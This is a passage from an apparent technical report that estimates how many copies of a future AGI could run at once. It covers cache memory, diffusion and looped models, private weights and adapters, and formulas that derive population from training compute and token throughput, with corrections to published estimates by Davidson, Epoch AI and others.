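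The table compares the cache memory one copy needs for a context of 100,000 tokens. The last column shows how many of these caches would fit in 570 GB, the space left on an eight-chip server in the 70-billion-parameter example. The models differ in size, so the column compares only their caches. The DeepSeek figures leave out the fixed amount of memory for recent tokens.

| Model | Memory per copy | Copies in 570 GB |
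|---|---|---|
| Dense 70-billion-parameter example | 16.4 GB | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (hybrid) | 2.1 GB | 270 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (compressed, sparse) | about 0.36 GB | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (compressed, sparse, shared) | 0.09 GB | 6,400 |

Fixed-size states also take time to process, because the chip has to read and rewrite every copy's state at every step. *SketchSSM* (2026) measured three recent hybrids at the largest batch that fit, and found that linear attention took 42% to 75% of decode time. In contrast, *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the ordinary layers take most of the time at long contexts. The results probably differ because the ordinary layers in *SketchSSM*'s hybrids use 8-bit caches or sparse attention, which makes them faster and leaves linear attention with the largest share of the time.

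### Diffusion language models

The designs described so far write one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and fills in or corrects many of them in each pass. The chip therefore reads the weights fewer times, but the model may compute every position in the block several times.

Suppose a diffusion version of the 70-billion-parameter model finishes a block of 32 tokens in eight passes and recomputes all 32 positions in each pass. It produces four tokens each time the chip reads the weights, so a single copy on one H100 could run at about 190 tokens per second instead of 48. But each token takes eight times as much arithmetic, so the chip reaches its arithmetic limit at about nine copies, with a total output of about 1,800 tokens per second. An ordinary model could reach 14,300 with a large enough batch.

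Tests on real systems show the same reversal. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) found that block diffusion, which generates text one block at a time, was faster than ordinary decoding up to a batch of two or four, depending on the prompt, and slower beyond that. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, also found that ordinary models produce more tokens in total than diffusion models when a server handles many requests together. They conclude that open diffusion models need fewer passes per block to compete on speed.

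A diffusion model can also use the other designs. *DiffuMamba* (2025) built one on the Mamba state-space design. At 1.3 billion parameters, with a batch of eight and 16,000 tokens of text, this model was 3.5 times as fast as a diffusion transformer, but the two were equally fast with 1,000 tokens or fewer.

On current evidence, diffusion would suit a developer that wanted a few very fast copies of an AGI, but an ordinary model would allow a larger population unless diffusion models learned to finish a block in one or two passes. Speculative decoding involves a similar tradeoff, because the large model wastes arithmetic on drafted tokens that it rejects. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* limits this waste by checking fewer drafted tokens when the server is busy.

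### Looped models and latent reasoning

A model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing a longer chain of reasoning. A looped transformer uses more computation on each token by passing it through the same layers several times. Four loops through a 70-billion-parameter model take as much arithmetic as one pass through a 280-billion-parameter model, but the weights still occupy 70 GB.

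Looping saves only storage. The weights don't fit in the chip's fast on-chip memory, so the chip has to read them again on every loop. Arithmetic and reading weights both take four times as long, and the maximum throughput of one H100 falls from 14,300 tokens per second to about 3,600. If each loop stores its own keys and values, the cache also grows.

A larger model without loops seems to perform better than a looped model that uses the same computation. *Does the Mixer Matter?* cites an experiment in which looped transformers beat ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but closed only about 34% to 50% of the gap between those models and an unlooped model that used the same computation as the looped ones. Looping therefore makes most sense where memory is scarce, such as on a personal device. A data centre that shares one set of weights among hundreds of copies gains little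 from storing fewer weights.

In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal numbers directly into the next step instead of choosing a token and reading it back. Each step takes about as much computation as writing a token, so the method saves computation only if the model needs fewer steps to reach an answer. It would also make AI populations harder to estimate from token counts, because much of the reasoning would produce no tokens.

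### Copies that change their own weights

Today's language models generally keep the same weights from one task to the next. A person in a new job spends months learning it, and an AGI might have to do the same. If a copy learned by changing its weights, its weights would differ from those of every other copy after its first day at work. Brain-like AGI, a hypothetical system with learning algorithms like those of the human brain, would probably learn this way.

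When each copy has its own weights, a chip can run far fewer copies, because the server has to store and read a separate set of weights for each one. The dense model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 of an H100's 80 GB, so only one copy fits on each chip. If the copies shared weights and had very short contexts, the chip would have enough compute to run about 1,400 of them at 10 tokens per second each.

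The single copy would run at up to 48 tokens per second, so it could do the work of nearly five copies at the slower pace. The loss in output is therefore about 300-fold rather than 1,400-fold. A chip could also serve several individuals in turn, but it would have to load 70 GB each time it switched.

The table extends the comparison to longer contexts. Its figures are original calculations from the decode formula and the H100's specifications, not measurements. They exclude communication and the time spent on prompts, and they assume that a copy too large for one chip can spread over several.

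| Context per copy | Shared weights: copies' worth of work per chip | Private weights: copies' worth of work per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1,430 | 4.8 | 300 |
| 8,000 tokens | 228 | 4.7 | 48 |
| 100,000 tokens | 18 | 3.9 | 5 |

One copy's worth of work is 10 tokens per second. Private weights increase each copy's memory by a smaller factor at long contexts, because each copy already has its own cache. At 100,000 tokens, each copy has 16 GB of private data, and adding 70 GB of private weights makes that about five times as large. With a cache as small as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, the factor returns to about 300.

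Giving each copy private weights raises its cost even more if the model is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters besides its lookup tables. At one byte per parameter, each private set would need seven H100s, although the model uses only 16 billion parameters to write a token. A dense model with 16 billion parameters does about the same amount of arithmetic per token, and four private copies of it would fit on one H100. A developer whose AGI depended on private weights would therefore have good reason to prefer a small dense model, even though mixtures have made today's copies cheap to run.

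The calculation also assumes that learning requires no extra computation or memory. A training step needs roughly three times the arithmetic of running the model, and extra memory for intermediate results and the calculated changes to the weights. An H100 running one private copy has plenty of unused computing capacity for this, but little free memory.

### Learning without private weights

The penalty depends on how many private bytes each copy has, so a copy that changed only a small part of the model would avoid most of it. An adapter does this by keeping the original weights fixed and adding a small trainable correction. In LoRA, the most common kind, the correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices.

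These thin matrices typically have 16 columns. At that width, adapters for every weight matrix in the layers of Llama 2 70B contain about 207 million numbers, or 0.3% of the number in the model. At one byte per number, they take as much memory as 1,300 tokens of cache in the running example. An eight-chip server with 8,000-token contexts would have room for about 375 copies with their own adapters, compared with 435 without them. With 100,000-token contexts, the adapters would reduce the number of copies by about 1%.

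Engineers have already built servers that run many adapted models on shared base weights. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) keeps one set of base weights on each chip and applies a different adapter to each request in a batch. It had 12 times the throughput of existing servers when running many adapted models on the same cluster, and it added 2 milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) stores adapters in the server's ordinary memory and moves them to the chip when a request needs them, which lets a single chip serve thousands of adapters.

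Adapters may limit how much a model can learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on programming and mathematics learned substantially less with adapters of the usual size than with full retraining, though they kept more of their other abilities. An adapter may be enough for a model to learn a company's procedures, but perhaps not to master a new profession.

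Some recent architectures update weights as they process text. In linear attention, the state is a small matrix of private weights that each copy updates with every token, which is why reading and writing states takes so much time in the *SketchSSM* measurements. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) went further in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, training some of a model's ordinary weights on the text it was processing. Their 3-billion-parameter models improved with longer contexts as much as models with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. A server running many such copies would still have to hold each copy's changed weights separately, so the size of those weights would determine how many copies could run.

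A copy can also keep what it learns as text, by writing notes and later reading them back into its context. This needs no private weights, and cache compression has greatly reduced the memory it takes. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a million tokens take up 0.9 GB. By Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, a million tokens is about four working days of thought, so a copy that worked for a year would have to summarise its notes or search them. Text is also easy to pass on. In DeepSeek's system for teams of agents, a new team member can start with a snapshot of everything the leader has done so far. But some skills are hard to write down, and a copy that relied on notes would have to reread them for every task.

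Periodic merging would let the weights improve while the copies still shared them. Copies would send their most useful experience to a central training run, which would update one model and distribute it to all of them, perhaps every hour or every night. Between updates, each copy could rely on notes or an adapter.

Developers already merge models on a small scale. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate each specialist in that specialist's field. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it combined more than 40 such specialists, some of which could have different architectures. One model can therefore absorb what dozens of others have learned, at least when the developer plans the process and has suitable training data for each field.

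Merging the experience of millions of copies would be a much larger task. A model that trains on new material tends to get worse at what it learned earlier, and a model of fixed size can store only a limited amount. Lessons from different workplaces may conflict, and some employers would not want lessons from their workplaces shared. However, the copies would probably learn many of the same things, and large training runs already combine updates from thousands of chips working on different data.

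The computation needed for learning looks manageable. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, compared with 2 for writing it. Even if the developer trained the shared model on every token its copies wrote, learning would take about three times as much arithmetic as the work. Training also processes text in parallel, as prefill does, so it uses the chips more efficiently than decode. For copies with short contexts, training a shared model this way costs far less than giving each copy private weights.

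## Counting copies from the size of the training run

When a training run ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Some forecasters therefore estimate the number of copies by dividing the training cluster's computing speed by the speed needed to run one copy.

The method needs no forecast of chip sales or company budgets, because any developer that has trained an AGI must have had the chips to do it. But the result depends heavily on how much training the AGI needed. The method also doesn't cover whether the developer could quickly get more chips, which depends on hardware supply.

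### Davidson's calculation for GPT-4

In his Planned Obsolescence post, Davidson reached his figure of 300,000 simultaneous GPT-4 tasks as follows:

- Training compute: about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an outside estimate
- Speed of the cluster: 3 × 10^25 FLOP over four months, or about 10^7 seconds, is 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- Cost of one token: about 10^12 FLOP
- Output: 3 × 10^18 ÷ 10^12 = 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second

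Davidson did not know how large GPT-4 was, so he inferred the compute needed to run it for one token from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model when the developer uses about 20 training tokens for each parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters would then train on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Running the model takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 10^12 FLOP per token.

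Stewart Hunter and Taylor make two mistakes when they repeat this calculation. They give training compute as 2 × parameters × training tokens, but the factor should be 6. With a factor of 2, the same training compute would imply a model of nearly 900 billion parameters. They also divide 2 × 10^25 FLOP by 115 days and report 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is the result for 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The pace of 10 tokens per second comes from Davidson's definition of expert-level AI, which requires each forward pass (the computation that produces one token) to be as useful as 0.1 seconds of an expert's thought. GPT-4 did not meet that standard, so his figure of 300,000 is a number of tasks, not workers. He applies the definition to a hypothetical GPT-6 that is as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher. Tens of millions of copies would join a few hundred people, which is how he gets a 100,000-fold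 increase in the workforce. The definition excludes a system that reaches expert quality by thinking for much longer than an expert would, although current reasoning models get many of their best results that way.

### Why the size of the model cancels out

Davidson could have skipped the number of parameters. The calculation uses three relations:

> training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens
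>
> cluster speed = training compute ÷ training time
>
> cost per copy = 2 × parameters × tokens per second per copy

Dividing the cluster speed by the cost per copy removes the parameters:

> AI population = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second per copy)

For GPT-4, the calculation is 3 × 10^13 ÷ (10^7 × 10), which again gives 300,000 copies. The cluster processed a million tokens per second during training. Writing a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so the same cluster can write 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens per second each.

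A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* made the same point without the algebra. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same data, takes ten times as much compute both to train and to run, so the ratio of training compute to running compute stays the same. This also holds for a mixture of experts, as long as both compute figures are based on active parameters.

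The number of copies depends only on the amount of training data, the length of the run and the speed of each copy. Davidson's forecast that the population rises tenfold with each generation therefore depends entirely on the tenfold increase in data. His GPT-6 would train on 10^15 tokens, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer that could not find or generate that much useful data might still build a larger model, but its training cluster would not run more copies.

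The length of the run matters because a developer can do the same training slowly on a few chips or quickly on many. Stewart Hunter and Taylor assume 100 days, close to their figure of 95 for GPT-4. devrandom's estimate of 1.2 million copies of Llama 3 70B, at 40 tokens per second, fits a much shorter run. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the formula gives the same number of copies if the run took only 11 days. The number is high because the cluster was large for a 70-billion-parameter model. Meta had built it to train other models too, and was still training one with 400 billion parameters when devrandom wrote.

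The formula also assumes that the chips do as much arithmetic per second when they run copies as when they train, but they usually do less during decode. If the chips reach 30% of their rated speed in training and 10% when running copies, the estimate for GPT-4 falls from 300,000 copies to 100,000. If utilization fell to 1%, as it did for the 70-billion-parameter model with 100,000-token contexts, the estimate would be 10,000. Cache compression could recover much of that loss, so architecture affects this method through memory even though the number of parameters cancels out.

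### The same training run with different amounts of data

In Method 1, Stewart Hunter and Taylor assume a fixed ratio of training compute to inference compute per token. For GPT-3, they divide 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP of training by 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token and get a ratio of about 900 billion. With this ratio fixed, they find to their surprise that the AI population is the same for a training run of any size.

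Training compute divided by compute per token is 6 × parameters × training tokens ÷ (2 × parameters), or three times the number of training tokens. A ratio of 900 billion therefore corresponds to 300 billion tokens, the amount of text that GPT-3 trained on. Fixing the ratio assumes that every future model will train on the same amount of text and that all additional compute will go into parameters. If training takes 100 days and each copy runs at 10 tokens per second, the result is always about 10,000 copies.

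Stewart Hunter and Taylor repeat the method with GPT-4, using 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training and either 1.76 trillion parameters or a tenth of that, in case GPT-4 is a mixture of experts. Their post gives ratios of about 60 billion and 600 billion, but those inputs produce 6 trillion and 60 trillion, which correspond to about 70,000 and 700,000 copies. They call Method 1 the least appealing of their approaches, and the formula supports that judgement because developers have greatly increased their training data since GPT-3.

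Their Method 2 assumes nearly the opposite, that the cost of a token stays flat while training runs grow. They start by estimating that ChatGPT has 26 million daily users who make 15 requests each, with 2,000 tokens per reply. That is about 9 million tokens per second, or 900,000 copies at 10 tokens per second. They then increase the number of copies in proportion to training compute. For a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the largest they think possible before 2030 based on Epoch AI's projections, this gives about 9 billion copies. The starting number is based on how much people used ChatGPT, so it could differ considerably from what the GPT-4 training cluster could have produced.

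The table applies the formula to that 2 × 10^29 FLOP run, with 100 days of training and 10 tokens per second per copy. The figures were calculated for this report.

| How the developer uses the training compute | Active parameters | Training tokens | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stays at GPT-3's level (Method 1) | 110 quadrillion | 300 billion | 10,000 |
| 20 tokens per parameter (Chinchilla) | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 28 million |
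| Model stays at 500 billion parameters (flat cost) | 500 billion | 67 quadrillion | 2.3 billion |

The hardware is the same in every row, but the highest count is more than 200,000 times the lowest. Neither extreme looks realistic, because the first row requires an absurdly large model and the last requires about 2,000 times as much training data as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. Chinchilla scaling is more plausible, but it still requires about 25 times as much data as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used.

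### Karnofsky, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

One of the best-known estimates comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argued that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power needed to train and run transformative AI. He assumed 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time.

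This is a total amount of work, so the number of copies the cluster could run at once depends on how long the training took. If training took a year, the cluster could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the cluster would have to be larger and could run 1.2 billion.

Karnofsky chose figures for AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036. His cost per copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training run is about ten times what the report expects to be available by then. He says that the central estimates would have strengthened his point. But a language model that uses 10^14 FLOP/s to write 10 tokens per second would have 5 trillion parameters, and using 10^30 FLOP to train it would take 33 quadrillion tokens, a thousand times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. The developer would need that much useful training material, though it would not have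 to be text.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Elsewhere in it, he estimated the population at perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at ten or more times human speed. He based this estimate on the chips that companies will use for inference, which outnumber those in a single training cluster.

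According to Stewart Hunter and Taylor, Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to keep inference costs flat, partly because OpenAI's prices had not risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He also assumed that a person's inner monologue runs at about 100 tokens per minute. This is a sixth of Davidson's rate, so the same hardware yields six times as many human-equivalents.

Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. But an AGI trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute can use the same compute per token as GPT-4 only if it processes about 10,000 times as many tokens in training, or if the developer runs a different model in its place. One way to replace it is distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The developer could then run many more copies than the formula gives for the large model, provided that the small one is still an AGI.

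Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly by the number of copies that can run, rather than calculating that number. He gave the definition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated it word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Under this definition, the resources used to train the model can run millions of instances of it, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei says the number of instances matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

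Applied to his definition, the formula implies that if ten times human speed is 100 tokens per second, a cluster that trained a model in 100 days can run a million copies at that speed only if the training used about 290 trillion tokens, nine times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total. At 100 times human speed, or 1,000 tokens per second, the model would need ten times as much training data. Running copies faster also reduces a cluster's total output, and Erdil's highest speeds for large models on H100s were between 100 and 200 tokens per second. Reading at 100 times human speed is much easier because prefill processes tokens in parallel.

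In the later essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for each one that people take. He uses the number as an illustration and does not derive it from hardware. If the country consisted of 50 million copies running at ten times human speed, they would amount to 500 million human-equivalents, and the 100-day run would need about 14 quadrillion training tokens.

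### Small models and reinforcement learning

Developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because extra training improves a small model, which is cheaper to run than a large one. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 210 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That takes about 10^25 FLOP, a third of Davidson's estimate for GPT-4. If both runs had lasted 100 days, DeepSeek's smaller cluster could have run 1.1 million copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the GPT-4 cluster could have run 350,000 copies of GPT-4.

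A developer can therefore double the number of copies by halving the model's active parameters and using the saved compute to train on twice as much data. But beyond a certain point, shrinking the model makes it worse than a larger one trained with the same compute, and it may no longer be an AGI.

Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of training data. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model has to write each attempt before it can learn from it, so each token costs about 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. If the model trains once on everything it writes, the formula becomes:

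> AI population = (3 × text tokens + 4 × reinforcement-learning tokens) ÷ (training time × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a developer added 10 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to the training run in Davidson's GPT-4 example and bought enough chips to finish in the same four months. The cluster could then run 700,000 copies instead of 300,000. The estimate would also need a smaller correction for utilization, since the cluster would already spend much of the training run on decode.

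However, reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason at length. If each copy needed ten tokens where a person needs one, the 700,000 copies would do the work of 70,000 people working around the clock. So more reinforcement learning could increase the number of copies while reducing the number of human-equivalents.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can reach a given level of performance with more training and copies that are cheaper to run, or with less training and copies that are more expensive to run. Epoch AI lists techniques for both. Training a small model for longer and distilling a large one increase training compute but reduce inference compute. Searching through possible solutions, sampling many answers and checking them, and reasoning step by step reduce the training compute needed but increase inference compute.

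Epoch AI summarises the tradeoff in a simple model:

> output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)^c

Doubling inference compute doubles output, because the developer can run twice as many copies. The exponent c describes how well training substitutes for inference. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a model trained with ten times the compute needs a tenth of the inference compute to do the same work.

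The effect on the population is larger than tenfold, because the training run also determines the size of the cluster. Suppose a developer reaches AGI with a tenth of the training compute by letting the system reason for ten times as long. If the run takes the same time, its cluster is a tenth of the size, and each task takes ten times as much compute. The cluster then does a hundredth as much work, so the population falls from 300,000 human-equivalents to 3,000.

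The first AGI could easily be this expensive to run, since a developer in a race would have reason to use extra inference rather than wait to finish a larger training run. The developer could then use distillation or further training to make copies cheaper to run. Epoch AI notes that training and inference compute can typically substitute for each other over only a few orders of magnitude, even when techniques are combined.

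In the same model, a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the most output when it uses c ÷ (1 + c) of that compute for training. With c = 1, training and inference each get half, and the AI generates about three tokens over its lifetime for each token it was trained on. With c = 0.5, training gets a third.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor use an even split of chips between training and inference, which they attribute to research by Epoch AI. They add that public statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a similar split there. If the company keeps training after it reaches AGI, its inference half is as large as its training cluster, so the count stays the same. If it stops training, it can run twice as many copies. A company that had used only 10% of its chips for the training run could run ten times as many copies on all its chips as on the training cluster alone.

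### If AGI learned as efficiently as a person

All these large populations depend on training taking far more compute than running a copy for a year. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares this with a human life, in which growing from a newborn to a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. In Karnofsky's estimate, training an AI takes several hundred million times as much compute as running a copy for a year.

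Measuring training compute in copy-years puts the estimates on the same scale. One copy-year is the compute needed to run one copy for a year. The population is the number of copy-years divided by the length of the training run in years.

| System | Training in copy-years | Copies on a 100-day training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| AGI that learns like a person, from Byrnes's ratio | 20 | 73 |
| GPT-4, from Davidson's figures | 95,000 | 350,000 |
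| Human-level AI around 2036, from Karnofsky's figures | 300 million | 1.2 billion |

The count of 73 is an original calculation (20 × 365 ÷ 100). To fit 20 years of learning into 100 days, the developer would have to run one learner at 73 times human speed or find a way to combine the experience of several learners. Afterwards, the same chips could run 73 copies at human speed. If nothing could speed up the learning, training would take 20 years, and the hardware used for it could run only one copy.

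In the appendix to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom argues that today's ratios may still be a useful guide for AGI, because children also take in a lot of data. The post estimates that a person's senses deliver about 6 × 10^15 bits in 20 years, compared with 2 × 10^14 bits in Llama 3's training text. But adults take in data at the same rate as children. If an AGI needed a similar stream of data to work, each year of running it would take about as much compute as each year of training, so after 20 years of training the ratio would still be about 20. Language models have a high ratio because they train on far more text than one copy could read or write in many human lifetimes.

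People may also learn for less time than would be ideal. Byrnes cites an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that Chinchilla scaling suggests a brain with as much capacity as ours would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died far too soon. A developer could give an AGI much more experience than a person gets. If the AGI had a million years of experience, the cluster that trained it in 100 days could run 3.65 million copies.

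Byrnes thinks the argument is partly true but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He doubts that the brain's memory is large enough, points out that people's skills tend to level off with practice, and expects the brain's learning algorithms to scale differently from transformers. Even if Shulman is right, a developer could stop training when the system reached human level, which people can reach in 20 years.

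The brain may also learn well largely because evolution tuned its innate settings. A developer might then have to train many learners to find settings that work as well. If it trained a thousand at once, its cluster could run 73,000 copies afterwards. Byrnes expects a much smaller search, because he thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error.

If training takes this little compute, the size of the training cluster is a poor guide to the AI population. A developer that trained its AGI on only enough hardware to run 73 copies might have thousands of times as much available to run it. A forecaster would have to start from all the hardware the developer could use and find some other way to estimate how much each copy needs.

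## Counting copies from tokens and tasks

A company that serves a language model to millions of customers produces a steady stream of tokens. Forecasters can estimate the size of that stream and work out how many human workdays it could replace, without knowing anything about how much training the model needed:

> human-equivalents = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens that replace one human workday

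Companies sometimes publish usage figures, which forecasters can compare with the hardware to estimate the number of tokens produced to within perhaps a factor of ten. The number of tokens needed to replace a workday is much less certain, because it depends on the task and how the model does it.

### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

In 2025, Epoch AI used this method to count the "digital workers" that OpenAI could run with GPT-5. It estimated the company's daily output in two ways:

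- From hardware: the 480,000 H100-equivalents that ran models could do about 10^25 FLOP per day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
- From usage: ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages per day, a figure extrapolated from 2.6 billion in June 2025. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter as much again for software that calls the model directly, that is about 20 trillion tokens.

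Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. As a check, Epoch AI noted that Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion per day. This is a loose check because Google's total probably includes tokens the models read as well as those they wrote.

If a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in a workday, and an AI needs as many to do the same work, 19 trillion tokens replace about 80 million workers for a day. GPT-5 used 0.8 to 8 million tokens per eight hours of human work on METR's software tasks, and at that rate the same 19 trillion tokens replace 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million digital workers and a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median implies that replacing a workday takes about 2.7 million tokens, 11 times the number assumed for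 a person.

These workers are human-equivalents, so the number of running copies could be higher or lower. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens per day are about 220 million per second, enough for 5.5 million copies running at 40 tokens per second each. In 24 hours, each copy would write 3.5 million tokens, which is about 1.3 workdays of human work.

The estimate does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. It applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and Epoch AI points out that there were many tasks the model could not do with any amount of inference. The chips were also busy serving customers, so OpenAI would have had to turn users away to put all these workers on its own projects. And even if the AI had been able to do any job, 7 million workers would have been too few for explosive economic growth, since the world's working population is several hundred times larger.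 They would still have vastly outnumbered the 10,000 or so people that Epoch AI thinks the frontier AI companies employed. (Dividing the same hardware by a common estimate of the brain's computing power gives only about 100,000 workers.)

### How many tokens replace a workday

Some forecasters convert a number of tokens into a number of workers using the speed at which people think, read or write. Stewart Hunter and Taylor collected four such rates, shown here with Epoch AI's.

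| Human rate | Tokens per second | Tokens per 8-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, thinking and speaking combined, 10 words per second (Davidson) | 13.3 | 384,000 |
| Thinking, 380 words per minute (Epoch AI) | 8.4 | 243,000 |
| Reading, 238 words per minute | 5.3 | 152,000 |
| Inner monologue, 100 tokens per minute (Aschenbrenner) | 1.7 | 48,000 |
| Typing, 52 words per minute | 1.2 | 33,000 |

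Davidson also gives his rate as 10 tokens per second, which would be 288,000 tokens per day. A forecaster who uses the typing rate will count nearly 12 times as many workers as one who uses Davidson's 10 words per second. There is no obvious way to choose between the rates, because none of them measures how much work gets done. For example, an engineer may spend a day finding the one line of code that needs changing and type very little.

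Measuring the tokens that a model needs to finish a task avoids this problem. If the operator throws away failed attempts and tries again, the calculation is:

> tokens per workday = 8 × tokens per attempt ÷ (success rate × hours a person needs for the task)

A model that uses 500,000 tokens on a one-hour task and always succeeds needs 4 million tokens for an eight-hour workday. If it succeeds half the time, it needs 8 million, plus whatever it takes to tell the successes from the failures. A program can usually score METR's tasks, but many jobs have no such program.

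Companies' token use suggests that the low end of Epoch AI's range is too optimistic for ordinary work. According to Epoch AI's 2026 article, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens per output token. If 800,000 tokens could replace a workday, Meta's models would have done more work than its staff, whereas if it took 8 million, they would have done about an eighth as much, which is easier to believe. Some of those tokens surely went to unneeded work, so Meta's figures can't establish the value of a token.

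### Thinking longer

Several ways of getting better results from a model increase the number of tokens per task. For reasoning models, AI 2027 assumes eight tokens of reasoning for every token of answer when it estimates how much OpenAI's staff used them. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, also read a lot. Epoch AI estimates that an average coding request from an agent has about 25,000 input tokens, compared with about 6,000 for the average query in a large sample of real traffic. An operator can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best one, which multiplies the tokens without making the user wait much longer.

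Stewart Hunter and Taylor's Method 5 allows for this with a factor called "capabilities per token". By their definition, a model with a value of 0.001 has to compute 1,000 times as many tokens as a person would to do the same work. They write the adjusted formula as:

> compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capabilities per token) = AGI population

The factor is on the wrong side of the division. In this formula, a less capable model would have a larger population, and a value of 0.001 would increase the count a thousandfold. The correct version is:

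> AGI population = compute × capabilities per token ÷ inference per AGI

Their printed results do move in the right direction. At a value of 0.1, for example, one of their estimates for 2030 falls from 49.5 million to 4.95 million. They consider values from 1 down to 0.0001 plausible, and their results go down to 0.00001, where the same estimate is 495. On METR's hour-long tasks, GPT-5 uses 3 to 33 tokens for each human token, which corresponds to values between 0.03 and 0.3.

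Stewart Hunter and Taylor also suggest averaging the factor over different kinds of work, and they treat a system with an average of about 1 as an AGI. But a simple average can be misleading. Suppose a model's factor is 10 for one half of a job and 0.1 for the other. It needs a tenth as many tokens as a person for the first half and ten times as many for the second, or about five times as many overall. Yet the average factor is about 5, which implies that it needs only a fifth as many. The tasks at which a model is least efficient use most of the tokens, so they largely determine how many workers it can replace.

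The same thing happens when a developer varies the amount of inference with the difficulty of the task. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on a deep mathematics problem and no extra on an easy one. If 1% of tasks were that hard, the average task would use 11 times the normal amount, and the population would be an eleventh as large.

Thinking for longer also slows each copy down. At 40 tokens per second, a copy that needs 800,000 tokens to do a workday's tasks finishes in under six hours, but one that needs 8 million takes about 56 hours.

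### Ord on inference scaling

To estimate how far thinking can replace training, Ord offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In other words:

> effective scale-up = pre-training scale-up × (inference scale-up)^0.7

By this rule, a developer whose model has had a tenth of the pre-training it needs can make up for the shortfall with 27 times as much inference. On the same hardware, that would reduce Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers to about 260,000. If the model had a hundredth of the pre-training it needs, it would require about 720 times as much inference, and the number of workers would fall to roughly 10,000.

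The rule probably fails at such extremes. Ord warns that many techniques for using more inference stop helping beyond a certain amount of computation, although developers have been raising that limit quickly. He notes that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest for work that takes people a long time and for tasks where a program can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming. An AGI that got its abilities this way might be cheap to run for some jobs and extremely expensive for others.

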